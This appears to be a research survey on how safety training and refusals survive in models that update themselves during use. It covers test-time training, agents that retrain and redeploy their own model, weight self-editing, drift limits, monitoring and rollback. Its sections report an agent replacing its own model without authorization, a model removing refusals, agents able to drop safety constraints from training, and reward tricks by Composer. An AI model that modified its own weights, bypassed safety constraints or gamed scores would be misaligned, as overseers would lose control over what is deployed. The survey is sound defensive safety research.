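Immunization might suit test-time training with a reset better than any other kind of self-updating model. Its main weakness is that enough training can overcome it, but here the provider knows in advance how many steps the model will take before each reset. Booster, for example, rehearses only one training step. That limitation matters less when the update is also one step long, because a single short step is unlikely to move the model off the plateau that Booster creates. This is only an inference, as no one appears to have tested an immunized model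 under ordinary test-time training.

There is one likely conflict. Tandon and colleagues choose their starting weights so that later updates help, and immunizing the model afterwards could spoil this. A developer could instead do both at once by adding a safety term to the loss that shapes the starting weights W₀:

L(W₀) = L_text + λ L_safe(W₁₂₈)

L_text is the prediction loss that Tandon and colleagues use. L_safe(W₁₂₈) is low when the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones after 128 updates on ordinary text. Tandon and colleagues' training program already computes gradients through the updates, so the idea needs few changes to it.

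Without a reset, test-time training becomes continual learning with many small updates. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle, and a model that updated after every 1,000 tokens would do so at least a million times before the next release. As with a rolling reference, the danger depends largely on whether the updates move the model in the same direction or cancel out.

A session can also affect the permanent model despite the reset. If the provider later trains θ on session transcripts, the training data may include answers from a θ′ that had become less cautious.

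### Which defenses are fast enough

Guo and colleagues report how much time SafeAnchor adds for models of about 7 billion parameters on two A100 GPUs. Measuring the sensitive directions takes 12.4 minutes per subject, and the safety test takes 4.8 minutes. Repair training takes about 5 minutes when the test fails, and the projection makes each training step 17.8% slower.

By comparison, a model of Tandon and colleagues' design with 760 million parameters takes 0.0086 seconds on a newer GPU to read 1,000 tokens and make an update. It could make more than 86,000 updates in the time SafeAnchor needs to measure its directions once. The models and hardware differ, but even if each update took a hundred times as long, the model could make more than 800 in that time.

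The gap between measurement time and update time is smaller for SEAL, because its updates are slow. Fine-tuning on one self-edit and testing the result takes 30 to 45 seconds, so one measurement takes as long as about 17 to 25 self-edits. A provider that measured the directions and ran the safety test after every 100 edits would add around 10 seconds per edit. That delay seems acceptable, but nobody knows whether 100 edits is too long to wait between checks.

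The table shows how often a provider could use each defense. The last column is an estimate, as is the cost of replay.

| Defense | Extra time | How often it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Immunization before release | None during use | Always active |
| Skipping the update when a request looks harmful | One quick check | Every query |
| Projection along stored directions | 18% per step | Every update |
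| Replay, with safety examples as 10% of the data | About 10% per step | Every update |
| Safety test on 200 requests | 5 minutes | After a long session, or several times a day |
| Repair training | 5 minutes | When a safety test fails |
| Measuring the directions again | 12 minutes | Several times a day |

Skipping the update is the simplest of these and probably the best place to start. If a request looks harmful, the provider can answer it with θ, whose refusals it has tested. The provider loses nothing by this, since it doesn't want the model to get better at that request. A false alarm does little harm, because the harmless request still gets an answer, just from a model that hasn't adapted to it. The check can't catch damage from harmless text earlier in a session, so a provider that carries weights forward would need another defense as well.

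Projection could help there, but it takes memory. In the 760-million-parameter model, the layers that change during use have 88 million parameters. Storing eight protected directions would take about 704 million numbers, nearly as many as the whole model has. If the model is reset between sessions, one stored set would work for all of them, because they start from the same weights.

SafeAnchor's measurement, test and repair would together take about 22 minutes if run once a day, or 1.5% of the day. Most of this is unnecessary for a model that resets. A model that keeps every update would rely on old measurements for most of the day, possibly through millions of steps. A provider could avoid this by using temporary weights to adapt the model to each user and making permanent changes in larger batches a few times a day, with time to test each one.

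### Aligning a model while it answers

Almost no alignment methods exist yet for models that update at test time. Antonelli and colleagues call for such methods and cite *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) as an early effort. That method adjusts the prompt and does not change the model's weights.

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias have the model answer, score the answer's harmfulness with OpenAI's moderation service, and change the embeddings slightly to bring the score down. They can't compute the gradient of this score directly, so they estimate it by trying N random changes U₁ to U_N to the embeddings X:

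g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Φ is the harmfulness score of the resulting answer, and μ sets the size of the random changes. Changes that raise the score a lot get a large weight in g, and the method then moves X in the opposite direction from g. It stops when the score falls below 0.1, usually after one or two steps. The altered embeddings still correspond to the same words.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five fixed models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. On 2,000 harmful requests written to get round refusals, flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 on Llama-3.1 and from 165 to 0 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 278 to 59 on Gemma 3, the smallest model. The same moderation service guided the method and graded the results, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. Harmfulness scores didn't rise on 210 harmless requests, but that check wouldn't catch needless refusals.

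In principle, a provider could run this method on θ′ straight after an update, since it makes no assumption about where the weights came from. It takes 8 to 29 seconds per prompt, which is slow for a chatbot, though answers that already score as safe don't need it. A bigger concern is that the method relies on the model's existing safety training, which Saglam and Kalogerias suggest may be why it did worse on Gemma. It could therefore become less effective as updates weaken the model's refusals.

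An earlier defense, *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does change weights during use. It adds a small detector that uses the model's activations after each answer to identify whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals) has succeeded. If so, the program stores the request with a refusal and trains the model on the pair, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. Before this training, nearly every jailbreak in the main tests worked. In the second half of each test, none did, and the model refused at most 2.3% of ordinary requests. The detector added 0.4% to the answering time, and training took an average of 0.67 seconds per request. But the tests mostly repeated one type of jailbreak, which makes it easy for a model to learn what to refuse.

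The detector reads an intermediate layer, and training changes only later layers, so the updates can't disturb it. In a version without this separation, Llama-3 wrongly refused 19.7% of ordinary requests instead of 0.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute such errors to updates that damaged the detector, which then passed on harmless requests as examples to refuse. A provider that uses a model's own activations to screen updates would need the same precaution. In these tests, the model was learning only to refuse jailbreaks, and the ordinary questions were included to limit over-refusal. The tests therefore don't show whether this defense would keep working while other updates taught the model new tasks.

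## Models that retrain or edit themselves

In test-time training, the model's weights change quickly, but the provider still writes the update rule. In two experiments from 2026, the AI system chose the update itself. In one, an agent decided to retrain the model it ran on, and in the other, a model wrote new values into its own weights without any training. Many of the defenses described so far are parts of a training program, so they have no effect on an update that bypasses it.

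### An agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system in which separate copies of one open-weight model ran a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into a made-up query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

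The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could edit the application's code, and it also had the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, so it fine-tuned that model and replaced it. The application and future copies of the agent then ran on the new model.

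Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. Access to weights and training tools made them more likely to propose it, and a clear fix in the application's code made them less likely to. Proposing fine-tuning looks more like ordinary engineering judgment than an attempt to escape control, since retraining is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language.

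However, Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. That fits the 2023 finding that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. Losing one learned refusal is a much narrower result than a rise in attack success rate (ASR), so the experiment shows the damage can happen but not how much to expect. In another demonstration, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and later repeated it without access to the source.

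Sharing the model makes both problems worse. A query translator that fails to refuse a request may do little harm, but the same weights also run an agent that can execute commands and train models. The next agent to maintain the system would start from the less cautious version, and if it retrained the model again, the model could become even less cautious.

### Who enforces a constraint

The operator of such a system could build SafeAnchor's projection into the agent's training tools, but the projection would protect the model only if the agent used those tools and left the settings alone. An agent that can code could write its own training program and leave out the projection without meaning any harm. SafeAnchor can slightly reduce how well a model learns, so an agent told to raise a score might find that training works better without it.

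Replay has the same weakness when the agent picks the data. An agent fixing a query translator will collect example queries and has no obvious reason to add refusals.

The agent that doubleAI placed inside a training run has even more freedom. It reads the network's internal state to find out what the network is failing to learn, and builds its own tools to fix the problem. It can change every part of training that holds a fine-tuning-stage constraint: the data (replay), the objective (penalties), the update rule (projections), and the architecture (gradient-blocking layers). It could therefore remove any of these constraints in the normal course of its work.

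One solution is to have the agent submit data and a few settings to a program it can't alter, which trains the model and applies the constraints. This recreates the commercial fine-tuning service that most defenses assume, with the agent as the customer. It works only if the agent has no other way to change the deployed model's weights.

### Editing weights without gradients

A model can also change its weights without a training program. Fan and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 its own graded answers to 256 practice math problems. They also gave it a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, to answer problems or inspect its activations. The surrounding program blocked any code that computed gradients or ran an optimizer.

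In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had hit a length limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model therefore looked for what kept it from stopping. It averaged its activations at layer 8 over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction u from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. It then edited the two matrices through which that layer writes its output:

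W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This shrinks the layer's output along u by 5%. The change amounted to only 0.6% of one matrix's overall size and 0.1% of the other's. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The 6.6-point gain came from a later session and a simpler edit. The model added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text, and raising the bias makes older material fade from the summary sooner. Fewer answers ran out of space, and accuracy reached 63.8%.

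These results measure accuracy on math, so they don't show how the edits affected refusals. The edit to layer 8 was probably too small to affect them much. Even if refusals depend on the direction u, 95% of what the layer writes along it would remain. The bias edit is harder to judge because it affects so many layers. If older text fades sooner, a developer's rules at the start of a long session might fade too, although the model's other attention layers can still attend to them. The math tests wouldn't show this because each problem is separate.

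People can deliberately remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which have been edited in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. An edit meant to improve math is much less likely to remove refusals, but nobody has measured how often it does.

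### Only the largest model improved

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest never made an edit, and 90% of its attempts to run code failed. The 4-billion-parameter model edited its weights by adding random noise. It solved no problems in any of its 17 tests with an edit in place, but it kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tables of weights. It removed them all only at the end.

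The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it had already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had either made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model got further because it measured its activations before choosing an edit and dropped edits that failed its tests. This is only tentative evidence that the ability grows with scale, because it comes from one model family and very few sessions at each size. If the ability does grow with scale, damage to refusals may become harder to notice. A model that can no longer answer anything is easy to spot, but a more capable model will tend to keep the abilities it tests, so a loss of refusals could go unnoticed while its score improves.

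### Gradient defenses have nothing to work on

SafeAnchor's projection and the gate in *Gradient Immunity* both act on gradients during training, so they don't affect an edit that the model makes without gradients. Replay and data filtering don't affect such an edit either, because it involves no training examples.

A provider could still adapt the projection. Let Δ be the finished change to a table of weights, and let the columns of V be the directions to protect. The provider can then apply

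Δ′ = Δ − V VᵀΔ

no matter how the model arrived at Δ. Computing V still takes gradients, but the provider can do that separately. This is only a suggestion, and it would be most reliable for small edits, because V describes how sensitive the model is near its current weights. The provider would also have to test accuracy again, since Δ′ isn't the edit that the model tested.

In Fan and colleagues' setup, every edit passes through one function, which already rejects changes to certain tables and edits that only multiply a whole table by a constant. This function would be a convenient place to add such a rule, which would then apply to every edit, regardless of the reasoning or code that produced it.

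It would also need protection from the model's other code. In the nine sessions from the first round of experiments, the model's Python code ran under the same user account as the surrounding program, and nothing stopped that code from reading other files. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs afterwards. None had opened a weight file or an unseen test problem, though the smallest model had loaded part of the surrounding program and created an empty folder beside it. Checking afterwards is reasonable in an experiment, but a provider that deploys a model should block that access in advance.

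### The acceptance test

In the first round, the model judged its own edits. For the second round, Fan and colleagues added an acceptance test. The surrounding program tests a proposed edit once on practice problems that the model can't read or use during the session, and the model then decides whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three, each more accurate than the one before.

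Each session started from the original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether many accepted edits would work safely together. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) lists interacting updates and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improving systems.

The acceptance test is only partly independent, because the model still makes the final decision. The 9-billion-parameter model, which had no such test, submitted edits that it had not judged helpful. A provider should have the outside program reject any edit that fails the test.

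The choice of test matters just as much. An accuracy test with no harmful requests can't show whether a model has stopped refusing them, and the 9-billion-parameter model's tests couldn't detect lost accuracy. Even large changes to the weights can have little effect on a math score. While preparing a separate experiment on repairing damaged weights, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model with random noise. With noise 60 times the matrix's normal spread, the model still got 66.7% of a set of easy problems right, compared with 69.8% before. At 200 times, it got none right. Nobody checked refusals at the weaker setting, but a provider that checked only the math score might have accepted that model.

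A test of user satisfaction could be worse still, because it would favor edits that removed refusals users disliked.

The provider could add refusals to the same kind of test fairly easily. The original and edited models would answer the same harmful requests with the same random seeds, and the program would count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose eight of 200 answers changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back. If the edit had no effect, the chance of all eight changes being in that direction would be 1 in 2⁸, or 0.4%. A single change would mean little, because running the same model twice can give different answers. A matching set of harmless requests would show whether the edit made the model refuse too often.

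### What still protects the model

Immunization, tests on the new weights and control over deployment don't depend on how the update was made, though immunization is the least certain.

Immunization is built into the model's weights, so an agent can't avoid it by writing its own training program. But the agent may overcome it by accident. If the model learns too slowly, an agent trying to fix an application might train it for longer or raise the learning rate. Attackers can use both methods to get past immunization. Training on harmless queries would probably do much less damage than an attack, but nothing would prompt the agent to check for damage.

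Immunization may also help against small direct edits. Booster and BECON each create a plateau where a small change to the weights barely affects the harmful loss, whether the change comes from training or from the model's own reasoning. SEAM's trap could also work here, since it depends on the direction of a change, not its source. Neither argument covers large edits, and no experiment described here tests immunization against direct editing.

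Tests on the new weights are more dependable because they measure the model that people will use, but they find only the problems the provider tests for. A refusal test, for example, would have missed the sensitive information that Irregular's updated model had memorized. The provider also shouldn't use the updated model to grade its own test answers, which could easily happen in a system that uses one model for everything.

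Tests will miss some problems, so it matters who can deploy a new model. Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering work, yet together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorized. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all and on how the result is evaluated and approved. The simplest arrangement would let the agent train a copy but give someone else the permission to deploy it. A bad update would then stay in an unused copy, and the approver could run release checks and keep an earlier version to restore.

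Fan and colleagues also want a person to confirm every new version a model makes of itself, after it has been tested for safety as well as on the task. This is practical at the pace of their experiment, where the eight sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours each and only three produced an edit to review. A person couldn't review every version of a model that updates after every 1,000 tokens.

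Tests and deployment permissions also depend on whoever runs the model. Irregular studied a self-hosted system, the kind an organization might set up to save money or keep its data private. Such an organization may have no safety test of its own. Immunization is the only one of these protections that the model's original developer can build into the weights before release.

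## Limiting total change, monitoring drift and restoring earlier versions

Most of the defenses described so far are meant to make each update safe. A provider can instead assume that some updates will do damage, and so limit how much the model changes in total, watch for signs of trouble and keep earlier versions to restore.

### When safety work no longer comes last

Developers usually do safety training and testing last, so nothing disturbs the result unless someone fine-tunes the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that safety training loses this advantage of coming last when models keep learning.

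Everyday work becomes another phase of training for such an agent, with doing the job well as its objective. A developer can remove training tasks that would teach bad habits, but by default nobody screens real work that way. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. That is only an analogy, but real use can reward tricks. Composer, for example, learned to issue invalid commands to avoid bad scores.

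The post describes filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data as the strongest current protection against adversarial fine-tuning. Continual learning also weakens this defense, because the model could pick up the missing material from its users. An attacker could also feed the model harmful examples one at a time, which would be harder to catch than a whole dataset.

A provider that runs the updates can still follow each one with safety training and tests. But it has to pay for both with every update, and a model that updates after every 1,000 tokens leaves no time for either.

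### Bounded updates

The LessWrong post considers these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded, meaning that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release. It gives no formula for a bound. The simplest would be a maximum distance R from the tested weights θ₀. Whenever an update took the model beyond that distance, the training program would pull it back:

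θ ← θ₀ + R (θ − θ₀) / ‖θ − θ₀‖

Suppose R is 3 and each update moves the weights by 0.1. If every update points the same way, the model reaches the limit after 30 updates, or about six days at one update every five hours. If the directions are random, it typically takes about 900 updates, or half a year, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of updates. Once it reaches the limit, the model can learn something new only by undoing part of an earlier change.

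The Oxford essay proposes a softer rule: a model that drifts too far must be evaluated again, and can keep learning if it passes. The provider should still measure drift from the original version, since measuring from the most recently evaluated version would create a rolling reference.

### Storing lessons as text

The LessWrong post favors having agents store what they learn as readable text. A person or another model could then check the notes for worrying changes in the agent's goals. A filter could check only what the agent had kept instead of everything it had seen. If the agent's behavior moved too far from that of the tested version, the provider could delete the notes. With frozen weights, that would restore the tested model exactly.

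Text memory can still change behavior for the worse. If an agent writes down that users who object to refusals usually have good reasons, the note could make it give in more often, much as training would. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that stored notes can also reinforce themselves by influencing what the system retrieves later.

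Months of notes are hard to test, too. Testers can invent a memory of the same length, but according to the post, they probably could not reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without anyone stealing its weights.

The main objection is that text may not be enough. The post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI couldn't invent whole new fields while holding centuries of new knowledge only in its context window, the text it can see at once. According to the post, the hardest tasks, such as cancer research, might indeed need unbounded weight updates, but text may be enough for most jobs.

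Unless competitors or regulators push them to do otherwise, companies may keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. The post describes this as plausible but leaves its likelihood uncertain. The public would then get fixed models, while company staff would use versions that had changed since the last test.

### Daily character training

For agents whose weights do change, the LessWrong post suggests a little character training every day. Character training teaches a model general dispositions, such as honesty, that should carry over to new situations. The post bases the idea on Cursor's release cycle, but Jackson and colleagues describe no character training. The post added that step, and nobody appears to have tested it.

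This training might not need to undo all the damage. Suppose each day of learning costs the model 2 points on some safety score, and character training then closes a fixed share r of the gap between the model and its original. After many days, the gap left after training settles at

2(1 − r) / r

The model ends up 2 points below the original at the end of each day if r is 0.5, and 18 points below if r is 0.1. Without character training, it would lose another 2 points every day.

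The calculation assumes that the training works equally well every day and always has the same target. It also leaves out over-refusal, which rose sharply when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed supplied refusals. A provider could limit that risk by training only when a test fails, as SafeAnchor's repair does. The provider would also have to decide which versions to train, because if it released versions as often as Cursor does, a daily session would cover only about one release in five.

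### Proving that a change was limited

A provider can measure how far its own weights have moved, but an outsider can't check the figure without seeing them. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, offer a way round this. Whoever updates the model publishes a cryptographic commitment to the new weights W*, and the trusted original W₀ has a commitment too. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, which hides its contents and prevents anyone from swapping them later. A short certificate then proves that the change, Δ = W* − W₀, stays within one of three limits, without revealing the weights:

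- **Size:** the square root of the sum of all the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** the change is a sum of at most r simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. A LoRA update of width r has this form.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights have changed.

The protocol checks an update's size by multiplying every change by a random +1 or −1 and adding up the results. A large update tends to make some of these totals large, so the certificate proves that each of 40 totals is below a threshold. The protocol checks rank by turning the weights into polynomials and comparing them at a random point, where an update of too high a rank almost never matches. It checks sparsity using random weighted sums.

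Shang and colleagues certified a LoRA update to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The certificate was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight changes. Producing it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. If production time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 7 billion would need almost six hours on one core. That is longer than Cursor's whole cycle, although the work splits easily across many cores.

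The size check looks weaker than the paper reports. The published threshold is

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where m is the number of totals and δ is the acceptable error rate. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε. For an update 1.5 times the allowed size, each total has a standard deviation of 1.5ε, so the chance that any of the 40 exceeds the threshold is only about 13%. Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 of 500 such updates, so their program may have used a stricter rule. Under the published one, an update would have to be nearly three times the allowed size before rejection became almost certain.

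### A small change in weights can matter a lot

A certificate of limited size would be very useful if it guaranteed a limited change in behavior. Shang and colleagues give the condition under which it would. If f(x; W) is the model's output for input x, then

‖f(x; W*) − f(x; W₀)‖ ≤ L ε

Here L is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the weights. In a deep network, L can be very large. If each of 32 layers could multiply a disturbance by 1.5, a change near the input could grow about 430,000-fold. To guarantee that the output moved by less than 1, ε would have to be about 0.000002, so the model could barely learn. Most real disturbances grow far less, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

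Limits on rank and sparsity guarantee even less, because they allow changes of any size. For example, the rank-1 edit W ← W − u uᵀW removes the part of a matrix's output along a direction u, which could remove many of the model's refusals if they depend on u. The LoRA runs that gradually reduced refusals in the sequential experiments would also satisfy a rank limit equal to the LoRA rank.

Shang and colleagues say their method constrains how the weights change but not how the model behaves, and they want providers to test behavior separately. A certificate could still help a regulator confirm that a supposedly minor LoRA update wasn't a complete retraining.

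The limit also has to apply to the total change since the original version, because two updates of rank 8 can add up to a change of rank 16. GPT-2's attention matrices are 768 numbers wide, so after 96 such updates, or 20 days at one update every five hours, the total change could have any rank, even if every update came with a valid certificate. The sizes of updates can also add up, as the KL example with a rolling reference showed.

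### An early warning in a toy model

Because the distance a model's weights have moved is a poor guide to its behavior, a provider might watch for internal signs that refusals are weakening. In August 2026, a self-described outsider to the field reported a small pre-registered experiment on this idea. They taught a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, an ordinary skill and a refusal behavior, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task.

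During fine-tuning, a monitor tracked both the model's activations along a refusal direction and several measures of its gradients. It raised an alarm when these signals crossed thresholds that the experimenter had set before the final runs.

In all three runs, the alarm came at step 60. Refusals stopped at steps 210, 300 and 2,000, so the warning was early enough each time. But accuracy on the ordinary skill had already fallen below 90% between steps 10 and 20, at least 40 steps before the alarm.

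The experimenter also recorded the refusal margin, the gap between the logits for refusing and for complying. It started at about 10 and shrank smoothly, halving every 40 to 150 steps, even though refusals stopped at such different times. As in the two-word example of replay, the logits can shift a lot before the more likely answer changes. Once the margin is small, minor differences between runs can determine when refusals stop.

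A provider that only counts refusals could therefore miss most of the decline. It couldn't use the margin to predict exactly when refusals will stop, though, because a quantity that keeps halving never reaches zero.

The experimenter noticed the smooth decline only afterwards, so it wasn't a pre-registered prediction. In a second pre-registered test, with a different fine-tuning task, the alarm did go off 100 to 1,140 steps before refusals stopped in all three runs. In a control with a separate vocabulary, refusals held in two of the three runs despite the alarm. The experimenter counted these as false alarms, although the margin had shrunk by about 36%.

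Three runs of a toy model are weak evidence. An alarm that worked only half the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in eight, and these runs were almost identical except for computing noise. The toy model's refusals also weakened unusually slowly. If a large model's refusals are easier to disturb, they could disappear as quickly as the toy model's ordinary skill did. The experiment shows that an early warning is possible in one tiny network, but it doesn't show how much warning a real provider would get.

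The margin is still worth measuring in larger models, since a provider testing its own model can record the logits with little extra work. It may also be a better indicator of safety than the refusal direction, which was a poor one on Mistral.

### How often to test, and how many models

The late alarm shows that a provider has to test at intervals shorter than the time damage takes to appear. A rough way to set the number of updates between tests is to divide the loss the provider can tolerate by the largest loss it has seen from a single update. If it can accept a 4-point rise in ASR and the worst update so far added 1 point, it should test at least every four updates. An unusual update could still do more damage than any before it.

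The amount of safety testing needed depends as much on the number of models as on the interval between tests. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. SafeAnchor's safety test takes 4.8 minutes on two GPUs, so testing every version would require 2,400 pairs of GPUs running around the clock. Companies of that size could afford about five pairs each, though larger models would need more.

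In Chan's other scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning. Testing all of these roughly 3 billion models daily would take 10 million pairs of GPUs. The provider could test a random sample to estimate the average drift, but the sample would usually miss rare failures. If one assistant in 10,000 had stopped refusing harmful requests, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

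Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update is ideal but consider it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user. They propose running copies of a system through long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test the copies. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a model's behavior will change.

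They admit that this could fail. Tiny differences between models might grow exponentially, as they do in weather, and the simulations could miss rare histories that lead to bad behavior. They therefore recommend pausing learning, or rolling it back, when the monitor can no longer predict the model well. They report no experiment with this proposal.

Repeated tests can also become less reliable. Chan warns that a model might overfit to them, especially if they become part of what it learns from. A provider can reduce this risk by switching off learning during tests and regularly replacing the questions.

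### What rollback loses

Storing old versions of a single model costs little. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so a year of versions saved every five hours would need about 25 terabytes. If safety declined steadily, the provider could find where it fell below a limit by testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the range. Eleven tests would be enough for the year's 1,752 versions. But safety doesn't always decline steadily. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that some tasks undid part of the damage from earlier ones.

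The main drawback of restoring an earlier version is that the model loses what it has learned since. If the damage began 100 updates ago, undoing it means losing about three weeks of learning. Retraining on the same data would recover the useful part but could also repeat the damage, so the provider would have to filter the data or add safety examples. The Oxford essay proposes detailed logs of what a model learned during use, which would help the provider decide what to leave out.

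Restoring an earlier version can't undo answers the damaged model has already given. Any notes or training data the damaged model wrote also remain unless the provider finds and deletes them.

Restoring the most recent version that passed its tests keeps the most learning, but that version may carry losses too small for the tests to detect. Restoring the original removes every loss, along with everything the model has learned since release.

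### What European law assumes

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again. Repeating the assessment after every update would make continual learning impractical, so Article 43(4) contains an exemption.

Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

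The exemption therefore covers only changes that the provider fixed in advance, though the provider probably doesn't have to fix the exact weights. Schnurr thinks it can cover learning from users' feedback, as long as the provider anticipated the effects and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that reading, a provider could, for example, declare that accuracy for any group of applicants would never fall below a stated level, and keep testing that it doesn't. This would be a form of bounded update that limits the model's behavior.

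It is unclear how specific such a declaration must be. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which gives them a reason to define it very broadly. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

Even an unplanned change requires a new assessment only if it is substantial, meaning that it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. One of Schnurr's borderline cases is a hiring tool whose user regularly retrains it on the latest year of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups.

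The law has had little effect on self-updating models so far. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classified by their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Even then, Article 43(4) will apply to a general chatbot or coding assistant only if it counts as a high-risk system.
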